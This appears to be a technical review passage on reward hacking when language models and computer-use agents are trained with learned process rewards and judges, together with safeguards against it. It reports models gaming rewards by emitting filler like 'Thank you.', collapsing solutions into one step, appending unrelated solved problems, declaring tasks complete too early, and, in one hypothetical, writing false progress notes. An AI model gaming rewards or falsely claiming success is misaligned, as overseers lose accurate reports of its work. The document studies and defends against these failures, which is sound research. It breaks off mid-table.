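At training step 270, the PURE model that trained only on PRM scores began to exploit them. It replaced its solutions with phrases such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The PRM scored these highly because it scored each step without information about whether a solution would follow. This is the "one harmless step, then stop" attempt from the first table. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used only the PRM.

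Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept PURE stable and raised its average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from nine more correct answers on one 40-question test, so the improvement in stability is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

Even with these checks, training could fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, a run with another model collapsed at step 365. The answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions that reached the right answer, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward helped little, because the model learned other kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

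A model can also put its whole solution into a single step. PURE treats a blank line as the boundary between steps. When Cheng and colleagues tried a different way of subtracting the group average, one that penalised solutions with more steps, the model stopped using blank lines, so the PRM had only one long step to score.

Rahman and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a formula that gives each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. A fully correct solution earns a total of 1 whatever its length, but training then standardises the step rewards over all the solutions to a problem, which favours short solutions. Suppose a problem has 16 correct solutions, 15 with ten steps and one with a single step. Their step rewards are 0.1 and 1, which standardise to −0.08 and +12.2. Training then adds the scores of later steps to each step, which brings the first step of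 a ten-step solution to −0.8. These values had a weight of only 0.2, but the model still learned to write one-step solutions.

In another exploit in *ScalePRM*, the model switched to an unrelated problem. The reward was only the PRM's final verdict, with no rules about format. Given a problem about the length of a walk, the model answered 2.5 when the right answer was 204. It then added a matrix problem and solved it correctly, and the PRM gave the whole response 1.0. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero.

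Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With that rule in place, a model trained with the PRM's verdict as its reward averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the correct answers. Two of those tests had only 30 questions each, but the result shows that a learned reward can work well once the format rules out an easy exploit.

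The problem-solving models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and not all of their exploits will carry over to computer-use agents. An agent can't split one click into two, and a step limit caps the number of idle actions. But the agent can still scroll or reopen files to earn step rewards. If it can issue several actions in a turn, as the agents trained on CUA-Gym could, it may also be able to bundle them into fewer scored steps.

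### Declaring a task finished too early

Computer-use agents can also skip steps simply by declaring the task finished. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports a case of this in a simulator of linked screens, where the agent has to click icons to get from one page to another, then choose "complete". A program gives the agent 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, so this is an outcome reward, with no learned step scores.

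Early in one training run, the reward rose rapidly while the average length of the agent's output dropped sharply. The agent had learned to choose "complete" too early or too often instead of navigating the pages. The paper attributes this to a reward that depended mainly on the agent's output in the last turn, and to every successful attempt ending with the same action. It doesn't explain how a premature "complete" passed a check for the target page.

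The researchers fixed the problem by restricting the agent mostly to clicks. Output length then stayed steady and the reward rose gradually. In the paper's main runs, the average training reward rose from 0.39 to 0.75, while accuracy on recorded test screens rose only from 63.5% to 64.4%. The test screens came from a part of the simulator that the agent had not explored during reinforcement learning, so the gap between the two gains may reflect poor transfer to new pages rather than further hacking.

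The paper doesn't measure how much the smaller action space hurt performance. In this simulator the effect was probably small, since nearly every useful action is a click. The Revenue task also requires typing and keyboard shortcuts, and the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished. An agent that seldom practises "complete" during reinforcement learning has to rely on what it learned about finishing from imitation.

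A later test on screens from real software is only partly reassuring. The agent correctly chose "complete" on 221 of the 230 screens where the task was finished. It was right on 64% of the 971 screens that called for a click, but the paper doesn't report how many of the errors were premature declarations of success.

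## Runs that track the learned reward against an independent check

When the reward rises during training, the agent may be getting better at its tasks, or only better at getting high scores from the judge that supplies the reward. To tell which, researchers can score the same training attempts with both the judge and a check that isn't used in training.

In their SeekJudge study, Wan and colleagues trained the same two agents on OSWorld's execution checks and on three model-based rewards. They also ran the execution check on every training attempt. This is the most direct test yet of how far a learned reward drifts from real success in computer-use agents.

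### How SeekJudge turns an attempt into a reward

SeekJudge builds a text timeline of the attempt from descriptions of its steps. For each step, a 9-billion-parameter model compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes what changed. It also identifies what the action hit, so "click 128, 453" becomes a click on a particular button. The same model then checks the timeline for anything the text leaves unresolved. If it finds something, it writes a question about one screenshot and answers it from that screenshot alone, for up to eight rounds. In the Revenue task, the timeline might record a paste into "Sheet2", and a question about the next screenshot could establish whether the header was pasted too.

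The model then gives the attempt seven scores from 0 to 100, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. It also puts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. A step that completes a subgoal gets +0.15, an ordinary correct step 0, a detour −0.05, and a harmful action or a false claim of success −0.15.

A small statistical model, the calibrator, combines five of the seven scores into a trajectory score. It leaves out the two that describe the task itself, because they are the same for every attempt in a group. The reward is

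R = trajectory score + 2 × mean step score

Suppose an attempt at the Revenue task takes ten steps, of which two complete a subgoal, one is a detour and seven are ordinary. The mean step score is 0.025, so the steps add 0.05 to the reward. They can add or subtract at most 0.3. Small differences in reward still matter when the trajectory scores are close together, as they may be when every attempt fails, because GRPO standardises rewards within a group.

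Every step in an attempt then gets the same advantage, so SeekJudge's default reward uses step scores to rank whole attempts, not to assign credit to individual steps. Because the step scores are averaged, an agent can dilute a penalty by adding steps. For example, a five-step attempt with two steps at −0.15 and three at 0 loses 0.12, and five more steps scored 0 would halve the loss. Pointless repetitions score −0.05, which discourages padding if the model recognises them.

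### Test results against the execution check

Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B separately on three parts of OSWorld: Chrome, LibreOffice Impress and operating-system tasks. Each part had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks. A run lasted 75 training steps of 64 attempts each, so the agent attempted each training task 200 to 400 times. The runs used no KL penalty.

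They compared SeekJudge with two other judges that gave only a pass or fail. CUAJudge comes from *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* by Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026). It lists a task's requirements, compares the software's initial and final states, and looks for evidence that the agent met each requirement. The other judge, from *OS-Themis* by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), selects milestones, verifies each one from the screenshots before and after it, and searches for overlooked failures before giving a verdict.

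The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three parts of OSWorld. Execution checks scored every agent, regardless of the reward it was trained on. Each test figure is the average of five evaluations, one every 15 training steps.

| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen, training tasks | Qwen, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution check | 46.6 | 22.91 | 56.2 | 30.15 |
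| CUAJudge | 37.7 | 24.50 | 45.5 | 25.11 |
| OS-Themis | 17.6 | 22.53 | 42.8 | 25.63 |
| SeekJudge | 38.9 | 27.99 | 48.9 | 31.63 |

On the test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with the execution check by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. The lead is convincing for UI-TARS, at 5.1 points, but the 1.5-point lead for Qwen is within the noise. The noise estimate is rough because it comes from three pairs of repeated runs.

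The execution check gave the best results on the training tasks but not on the test tasks. With so few tasks and so many attempts at each, the agents may have learned solutions that worked only on the tasks they practised. A developer with thousands of tasks, like those in CUA-Gym, might not see this disadvantage.

Averaging the five evaluations also favours rewards that help agents early in training. The agents trained with SeekJudge did best at all five, but those trained with the execution check improved steadily and might have caught up in a longer run. The agents trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis did worse at the last evaluation than at the first.

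*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse order in a smaller comparison. Its judge uses a screenshot of the finished task, with the important elements marked, as a reference answer. Training with this judge raised UI-TARS from 26.7% to 30.2% on AndroidWorld, while training with the benchmark's own rules raised it to 32.8%. The two results differ by three tasks out of 116.

GUI-Shepherd had already beaten an execution check on AndroidWorld by four tasks when Wan and colleagues described SeekJudge as, to their knowledge, the first model-based reward to match or surpass native rules in online training. All these differences are too small to establish that either kind of reward is generally better over short runs.

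### What the step scores added

Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions of the reward to find out which parts of it mattered. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Execution check | 43.00 | 30.43 |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.08 | 35.94 |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score | 24.25 | 33.62 |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score and step scores | 30.06 | 38.84 |

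Adding the step scores to the trajectory score raised test success by 5.2 points. The standard error of a difference between two single runs is about 2.8 points, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. The full reward beat the pass-or-fail version by only 2.9 points, and the pass-or-fail version already beat the execution check by 5.5 points, so step scores can't explain most of SeekJudge's advantage in this setting.

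Wan and colleagues also tried assigning credit to individual steps. Each step's reward was R plus twice its step score, and GRPO standardised these rewards across every step of all eight attempts. The table shows the change in test success from the default reward, in percentage points.

| Agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

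The average fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and hardly changed for Qwen. The two largest changes were in opposite directions, both on the operating-system tasks. The test set has only 12 of these, so a ten-point change is little more than one task. Shang and colleagues found gains from crediting single steps, but they standardised the step scores separately from the outcome. The results give no reason to expect a gain from Wan and colleagues' formula.

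### How the two pass rates moved apart

Wan and colleagues tracked how often the Qwen agent's training attempts passed the judge and how often they passed the execution check. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the check's. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the three parts of OSWorld.

| Reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the check's pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end |
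|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

With CUAJudge, the execution check confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement. With SeekJudge, it confirmed more than two thirds.

A judge that makes mistakes doesn't necessarily produce a growing gap. Li and colleagues derive the judge's pass rate from its error rates. If p is the true success rate, and FP and FN are the judge's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, then

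judge's pass rate = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p

Suppose the judge passes 20% of failed attempts and rejects 20% of successful ones. When the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, the judge passes 38%. When the agent improves to 40%, the judge passes 44%. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate shrinks from 8 points to 4, because the pass rate rises by only 0.6 points for each point of real improvement.

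If the judge's error rates stay fixed, its pass rate can't rise faster than true success. If we take the execution check as the truth, CUAJudge's pass rate should have risen by at most 5.1 points. The other 25 points came from changes in its error rates as the agent changed.

Some of that change could be harmless. At the start, more attempts passed the check but failed CUAJudge than the reverse, and the agent may have learned to make its successes easier to recognise, for example by leaving the finished slide on the screen. But this can't explain the whole final gap of +17.7, which means that at least 17.7% of all attempts passed CUAJudge and failed the check. If the check passed half of the attempts, CUAJudge would have passed about two thirds, and at least a quarter of those passes would have been wrong by the check's standard.

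If the gap was still widening at the end, it may have been larger than the final figures show. Wan and colleagues smoothed both pass rates heavily, so the last 20 training steps account for only about 64% of those figures.

A pass rate can also miss exploitation of the step scores, because an agent could raise its reward by collecting undeserved credit for subgoals without changing whether the judge passes the attempt. The published gaps also cover only the default reward, not the variant that gave each step its own score, which is closest to the step rewards used elsewhere.

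### Why a strict judge can show a small gap and teach little

OS-Themis had the smallest gain that the check did not confirm, at 2.9 points, but the agent trained with it improved only about as much as the one trained with CUAJudge. The check's pass rate rose by about five points with both, and average test success was 25.6% with OS-Themis and 25.1% with CUAJudge.

A strict judge withholds reward from real successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 25% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 40% of those successes and no failures. About 43% of groups of eight attempts would then contain no accepted attempt, compared with about 10% under an accurate judge. The agent learns nothing from such groups. The judge passes 10% of attempts, so the gap between its pass rate and the true success rate is −15 points. That gap may barely change during training, since there are no wrong acceptances to exploit.

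Li and colleagues made OS-Themis strict to limit wrong acceptances. In their tests on recorded attempts, the part that searches for overlooked failures raised the share of acceptances that were correct from 85.7% to 92.8%, but lowered the share of successes accepted from 88.4% to 82.3%. By their analysis, this trade strengthens the training signal only if wrong acceptances fall by more than wrong rejections rise. They warn that accepting too few successes makes learning slower and less stable. When they replaced the final verdict with a rule that every milestone had to pass, the system accepted only 5% of successes.

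Despite its strictness, OS-Themis worked in Li and colleagues' own training runs. Training with it raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 47.6% to 54.7% on AndroidWorld, compared with 51.7% for an agent trained with ZeroGUI's simpler judge. Li and colleagues ran OS-Themis on a 235-billion-parameter model, which accepted 82.3% of successes on their benchmark, while an 8-billion-parameter model accepted 69.4%. Wan and colleagues don't name the model they used to run OS-Themis and CUAJudge in their training experiments, so OS-Themis's weak result there may partly reflect a weaker model.

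OS-Themis can also add step scores to an execution check, which removes much of this problem because the check still rewards successes that the judge would reject. Hao and colleagues reached 58.6% to 60.3% on AndroidWorld this way, compared with 54.3% for the check alone.

### How much weight the gaps can bear

These runs lasted only 75 training steps, whereas some exploits in the experiments on text models appeared only after 170 to 480. Steps differ in size between experiments, but SeekJudge's small gap after 75 steps is weak evidence that the gap would stay small in a run several times as long. CUAJudge's large gap is more informative, because it shows that a judge and a check can diverge within 75 steps.

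Wan and colleagues fitted SeekJudge's calibrator to the execution check's verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents at tasks from the same three parts of OSWorld, then froze it. They didn't adjust CUAJudge or OS-Themis this way, so the comparison of gaps favours SeekJudge. When they trained UI-TARS on Impress with a calibrator fitted on other data, test success was 36.5%, below the 38.8% with the original calibrator but above the 30.4% with the execution check. They don't report a gap for that run.

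The execution check can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 judge with benchmark rules, and the human reviewer sided with the judge in 48 of the 71 cases where the two disagreed. The rules were therefore wrong on roughly 5% of all attempts, plus any on which the judge made the same mistake. This figure is only a rough guide to the OSWorld tasks used in training, because the test covered several benchmarks and used a different judge from SeekJudge.

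Errors at that rate could explain much of SeekJudge's 4.2-point increase in the gap, but they are unlikely to explain CUAJudge's. To account for all of CUAJudge's final gap, the check would have to reject valid work in at least 17.7% of all attempts, while Dong and colleagues' audit of OSWorld suggests a rate of only about 7% for an agent that fails half the time.

These runs also can't show whether agents exploited the execution check. The same program supplied both scores, so the gap between them is zero by definition. To detect such exploitation, someone would have to review the attempts the check accepted.

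### What other agent studies recorded

Xue and colleagues did use people as the independent check, and reached a more favourable view of CUAJudge. They trained agents in six applications over three rounds and had people judge 288 of the attempts. CUAJudge's acceptances were correct 98.0% of the time in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third. They concluded that the agents had not found a way to exploit CUAJudge.

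The sample was small, about 50 acceptances per round, but a problem as large as the one in Wan and colleagues' runs would probably have shown up. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Xue and colleagues used a KL penalty, and they generated 256 new tasks for each round, so their agents had less opportunity to learn tricks for particular tasks. They also used human judgments as the reference, and people may accept valid work that an execution check rejects. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

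Other studies have some of the necessary data but don't report a gap between the learned reward and an independent check. During training, Li and colleagues scored some validation tasks with rules and others with OS-Themis, so the two curves cover different tasks. They also warn that an agent could find screens or actions that exploit the judge's mistakes. *MobileRL* (2025) trained its agent on AndroidWorld with rules and, at the same time, on another set of Android tasks with a reward model that was 86% accurate. The learned reward rose less smoothly than the rule-based one, but the tasks differed, so one can't tell from the curves whether the agent exploited the reward model.

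*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* compares only final success rates. UI-TARS rose from 28.3% to 41.8% on OSWorld after training on the verdicts of a judge that saw the final screenshot, and to 43.2% when the researchers corrected the reward for the judge's error rates. The researchers estimated those rates on a separate set of tasks and assumed they stayed fixed, but acknowledge that the rates may shift as the agent improves, as happened with CUAJudge in Wan and colleagues' runs.

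Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a gap between the learned reward and real success. When they trained agents with StepCritic, a judge that often accepted failed attempts, the training reward was higher than with their own judge, but the resulting agents were worse, as with the weaker judge in *OpenWebRL*. Both results come from comparing separate runs, so they don't show when the reward and real success began to diverge.

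Step scores are harder to track than verdicts because an execution check doesn't score individual steps. Hao and colleagues report that StainFlow's average step reward rose from about 0.5 to 0.65 over 70 training steps. Successful attempts averaged 0.78 and failed ones 0.41, so more frequent success would raise the average even if scores within each group stayed the same. But the agent's test success rose by only 12 points, and an equal rise in training success would add only about 0.04 to the average. Most of the increase would then have come from higher scores within the successful or failed attempts. The agent may have made more real progress before failing, or it may have learned to keep the right objects on the screen. Plotting step rewards separately for successes and failures would show which group's scores rose, but people would still have to review the steps to tell whether the higher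 scores reflected real progress.

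## Which safeguards limit the exploitation of a learned reward

Some safeguards change the reward formula. A developer can add an outcome reward, make step rewards potential-based, or train on the lowest step score. Each reduces the incentive to pad an attempt or cut it short, but the agent still learns from the same reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. Other safeguards limit how far training can optimize those scores, make the scores more accurate, or detect exploitation early enough to stop the run.

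### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty lowers the reward for responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. Training subtracts λ × log(p_now / p_start) from each response's reward, where p_now and p_start are the response's probabilities under the current model and the starting model. An unusual response therefore needs a higher score for training to reinforce it.

Gao and colleagues left this penalty out of most of their over-optimisation experiments but varied it in one set. At any distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty made the true reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have, and widened the gap between the proxy and true rewards. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

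A penalty can still be useful because it makes training settle at some distance instead of drifting further. In the earlier illustrative curve, the true reward at distance d is d(1 − 0.3 log d), which peaks at d = 10.3. If the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of distance and the penalty is λd², training maximises d − λd², which peaks at d = 1/(2λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Distance where training settles | True reward there |
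|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.59 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.09 |
| 0.025 | 20 | 2.03 |
| 0.0125 | 40 | −4.27 |

With too large a weight, the model misses part of the improvement, and with too small a weight, it ends up worse than it started. The proxy score can't show which weight is right, so a developer needs an independent measure of success to choose one, just as they would to decide when to stop.

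Developers of computer-use agents disagree about the penalty. Xue and colleagues kept it when they trained agents with CUAJudge, while Wan and colleagues dropped it. This difference may be one reason CUAJudge held up better in the first experiment. OpenWebRL also used no penalty, and its agent improved a great deal with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so a penalty isn't always necessary.

### Removing the incentive to plan around the grader

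A KL penalty discourages both useful and harmful changes to the policy. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective restriction, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, aimed at multi-step reward hacking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the score on what the action led to.

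Suppose an agent working on the Revenue task can falsely write in its reasoning that it has already checked the header, and the PRM reads this note at the next step. The table shows how the PRM might score the two steps.

| Agent's note | Score of this step | Score of the next step | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

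If an agent writes a false note that makes its next step score higher, ordinary training reinforces writing the note. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) doesn't count that later gain. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues proved that under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current action.

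In the main test of MONA, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, and the training reward graded the code partly on those test cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that made the second step trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on held-out tests. Across ten random seeds per method, training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but better code. MONA also prevented multi-step hacking in a loan-decision task and a simple grid world, but such hacking could return when the approval depended on outcomes.

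MONA doesn't stop the agent from taking an individual bad action that the overseer likes. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited. They did not test it on computer-use agents.

PRO-CUA nevertheless has much the same structure, since its process reward model scores each action without using its result, and later scores don't count. The agents trained by He and colleagues improved, so short-sighted training can work on web tasks.

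The PRM of Shang and colleagues detects more bad actions because it scores each action after its result is available. MONA's protection therefore doesn't apply, since an agent can earn reward by shaping the evidence that the PRM will later use for scoring. A developer may have to choose between a PRM that is harder to manipulate over several steps and one that is more accurate on each step.

### Combining several reward models

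One reward model's mistake is harder to exploit when an agent's actions must also score well on other models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. If all five models give a correct action 0.55, while four give a wrong action 0.45 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 1.0, the wrong action has the higher average score (0.56) but the lower minimum score (0.45).

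| Combined score | Correct action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The mean favours the wrong action. The other two formulas don't, because they penalise disagreement.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues but made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the mean led to over-optimisation but the two cautious formulas did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious formulas reduced over-optimisation but stopped it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, and this lowered the trained model's final performance.

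Scoring with an ensemble of reward models multiplies the compute required, although sharing most of the network between them reduces it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate models.

Ensembles of reward models give limited protection because their members tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards, not just in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, optimisation converges on the policy that suits the members' average reward. If the members share a bias, the policy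 will therefore fit that bias.

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of failed attempts. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.8% of failures. If half of each judge's errors came from a shared blind spot, all three would accept about 10%, and training would steer the agent towards such attempts.

Computer-use judges seem to make similar mistakes, since a majority vote barely helped in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Requiring all judges to agree also makes a reward stricter. If each of three judges independently rejects 20% of successes, all three accept only 51% of them. Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues worked with text models, so the large benefits they found may not carry over to agents in graphical interfaces.

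### Retraining the reward model on new behaviour

A fixed reward model can become outdated as the agent changes. PRIME, a method developed on mathematics and programming problems, updates its process reward model (PRM) throughout training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME needs only a label for whether each new response was right, so no one has to annotate the steps.

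The PRM in such a method is itself a language model, and its step scores come from comparing two probabilities. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which uses a related method, gives the score of an action as

r = β × log(p_PRM / p_agent)

where β is a constant and p_agent is the probability under the agent before the update. If the PRM gives a click a probability of 0.4 and the agent gave it 0.2, the score is +0.69β. If the PRM gives it 0.1, the score is −0.69β. Training adjusts the PRM so that the scores of a better attempt add up to more than those of a worse attempt at the same task. Steps that are typical of successes then gain credit.

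Retraining the PRM on outcome labels can correct an exploit that the labels mark as a failure. If an agent learns to declare the Revenue task finished before it has saved the file, an execution check marks these attempts as failures, and the next update can lower the scores of the steps that led to them. But if the labels come from a judge that accepts the unsaved file, the PRM learns the same mistake. PRIME also requires yes-or-no outcomes, so it can't use partial credit directly.

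R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with its text. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to rank the highest-scoring responses in each group above the lowest-scoring ones. A second training term spreads the scores within a group further apart. R2M updates only a small attention module and the scoring layer, which adds little overhead to training.

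Huang and colleagues tested R2M on dialogue and summarisation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, R2M raised the win rate on a dialogue benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When they replaced the activations with random noise, the win rate fell to 26.4%, so the activations evidently carried useful information.

These results are impressive for an update that takes so little compute, but they don't show that R2M would stop an established exploit. If the reward model gives an exploit the highest score in its group, R2M treats the exploit as the better response and reinforces the mistake. For a computer-use agent, a method that adds new execution checks is more likely to correct such errors.

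### Giving the judge better evidence

Many wrong verdicts come from missing evidence, which neither a larger ensemble nor retraining can supply. In the Revenue task, the screenshots may not show whether the file on disk contains the new sheet. A judge that can use the computer after the attempt can open the file to check.

*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of judging an attempt between two models. A general-purpose model works out what a successful attempt should have changed and writes a short task to check it, such as finding the newly taken photos in the gallery. A separate agent carries out that task in the software. The general-purpose model then compares the agent's findings with the record of the original attempt.

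Checking whether a task was completed is usually easier than completing it. On AndroidWorld, an agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. ProRe's verdicts on attempts by three mobile agents were 93.7% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record of each attempt. At about $0.06 per attempt, 51,200 verdicts would cost roughly $3,100. Dai and colleagues left the use of ProRe in online reinforcement learning to future work.

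*Agentic Reward Modeling* tested this kind of judge in online training. Its system, VAGEN, starts with evidence that is easy to obtain, namely the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary omits the agent's plans because they may contain errors. If this evidence isn't enough, VAGEN retrieves earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the software only after that.

On OSWorld-Verified, VAGEN agreed with human verdicts on about 93% of attempts, compared with 85% for a judge that received screenshots and the action history. The published figures imply that VAGEN's false-acceptance rate was about 5% for the weak agent UI-TARS and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other judge's rates were about 11% and 25%. Both judges were easier to mislead when the agent was stronger, so false acceptances may become more common as training improves an agent.

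The researchers trained UI-TARS on 6,000 generated tasks with several judges. The untrained agent solved 22.4% of the benchmark. After training, it solved 30.5% with ProRe as the judge and 34.3% with VAGEN. On 361 tasks, the standard error of a difference is about 3.5 points, so VAGEN's lead over ProRe could be due to chance, but the gain over the untrained agent is convincing. The final scores don't show whether VAGEN's pass rate diverged from the agent's real success rate during training.

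Probing also takes time. With 16 attempts at each of 6,000 tasks, the judge had 96,000 attempts to assess. It averaged 15 steps per attempt when assessing the untrained agent, which would come to about 1.44 million steps at that rate. The environment has to stay in its final state until the judge finishes, and on a live website the judge must avoid changing anything. *VeriCUA* adds two sensible precautions. Its verifier can compare the final state with one saved before the attempt, and it can abstain when the evidence is inconclusive.

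A developer can also give the judge a reference image of the correct result. In GSAR, Zhang and colleagues used a marked screenshot of the finished task. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, accuracy was 64.4% without the screenshot and 90.2% with it. Training was also slightly faster than with the AndroidWorld benchmark's own checks, which had to query the device after every action.

A single reference image can mislead the judge when a task has several valid results, and it can't show a change that leaves no visible trace. The automatic marking was also wrong for 8.5% of the tasks examined.

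How a judge's work is organised also matters. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in their Universal Verifier to better lists of criteria. Earlier lists included requirements that the task never mentioned, or counted one mistake under several headings. The final version scores the list with and without screenshots to expose the agent's false claims, and searches separately for side effects such as an unrequested purchase.

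It also separates the quality of the agent's work from the result. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it cannot get past can earn full marks for its work, though the task still counts as a failure. This could make step scores fairer, since the agent could not have avoided the failure.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with human judgments but did not train an agent with it. In training, its strictness would deny reward to many real successes, which is also a drawback of OS-Themis.

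### Predicting exploitation before training

An audit before training can show which errors matter most. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used two rates to predict what a model would exploit first: how often the starting model produced a flawed type of answer, and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these rates the exposure.

For example, suppose 3% of the starting model's answers have one type of flaw and the judge accepts 40% of them, while 1% have a second type and the judge accepts 90% of those. In a training step with 256 answers, the first type earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards and the second about 2.3. The first is more likely to become an exploit, even though someone auditing only the judge would rank the second as worse.

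Lyu and colleagues ran GRPO 36 times on mathematics problems, with seven judges and no KL penalty. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the type of exploit with the highest exposure appeared first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first type in only six of those runs. In ten further runs, predictions based on exposure and recorded in advance were correct nine times.

This is a strong predictive record, but the researchers had made exploitation more likely by adding 14 known types of flawed answer to the fine-tuning data. They did this because the original model almost never produced such answers. Without the additions, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and a different one sometimes replaced it later.

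All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer in its group and so got a large advantage. Training on tasks that the agent already solves fairly often should therefore reduce the risk, but it also excludes the tasks the agent could learn the most from.

Developers of computer-use agents could do a similar audit without a list of known flaws. They would run the starting agent, score its attempts with both the judge and an execution check, and group the judge's wrong acceptances by type. Each type's share of all attempts is its exposure per attempt. Rare types are hard to find this way, because developers would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a type that makes up 0.5% of attempts.

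Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, predicted the kind of failure rather than the particular exploit. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of access-control rules. The rules covered 124,416 situations, so a program could work out exactly which reasons mattered in each one and compute the true reward of every explanation.

The researchers then weakened this grader in seven ways. Before training, they measured how often each weakened grader preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. In a short pilot run, they also measured how often all the answers in a group got the same score. Together, these measurements predicted whether a grader would be exploited, stop giving a useful signal, slow learning or do no harm.

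With one overly generous grader, the proxy reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87. The harm from the generous grader recurred in all ten replication runs and clearly exceeded the noise in seven, but its size varied in ways the researchers could not explain. Such an audit can therefore identify a dangerous grader without predicting how much damage it will do.

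Neither study involved computer use, where no program can compute the true reward of every click. People could still judge which of two actions from the same screen is better, then measure how often a PRM scores the worse one higher. That test resembles training more closely than overall accuracy does, since GRPO also uses comparisons within a group.

### Checking a sample during training

An audit of the starting agent doesn't cover behaviour that appears later in training. To catch it, a developer can set aside a sample of attempts during the run and have an execution check or a person judge them, without using the results as a reward.

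The sample size needed depends on how often the two disagree. For a gap g and a disagreement rate q, the number of attempts is roughly

n = 7.84 × (q − g²) / g²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. For a gap of 10 points, g is 0.1.

| Judge and check disagree on | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
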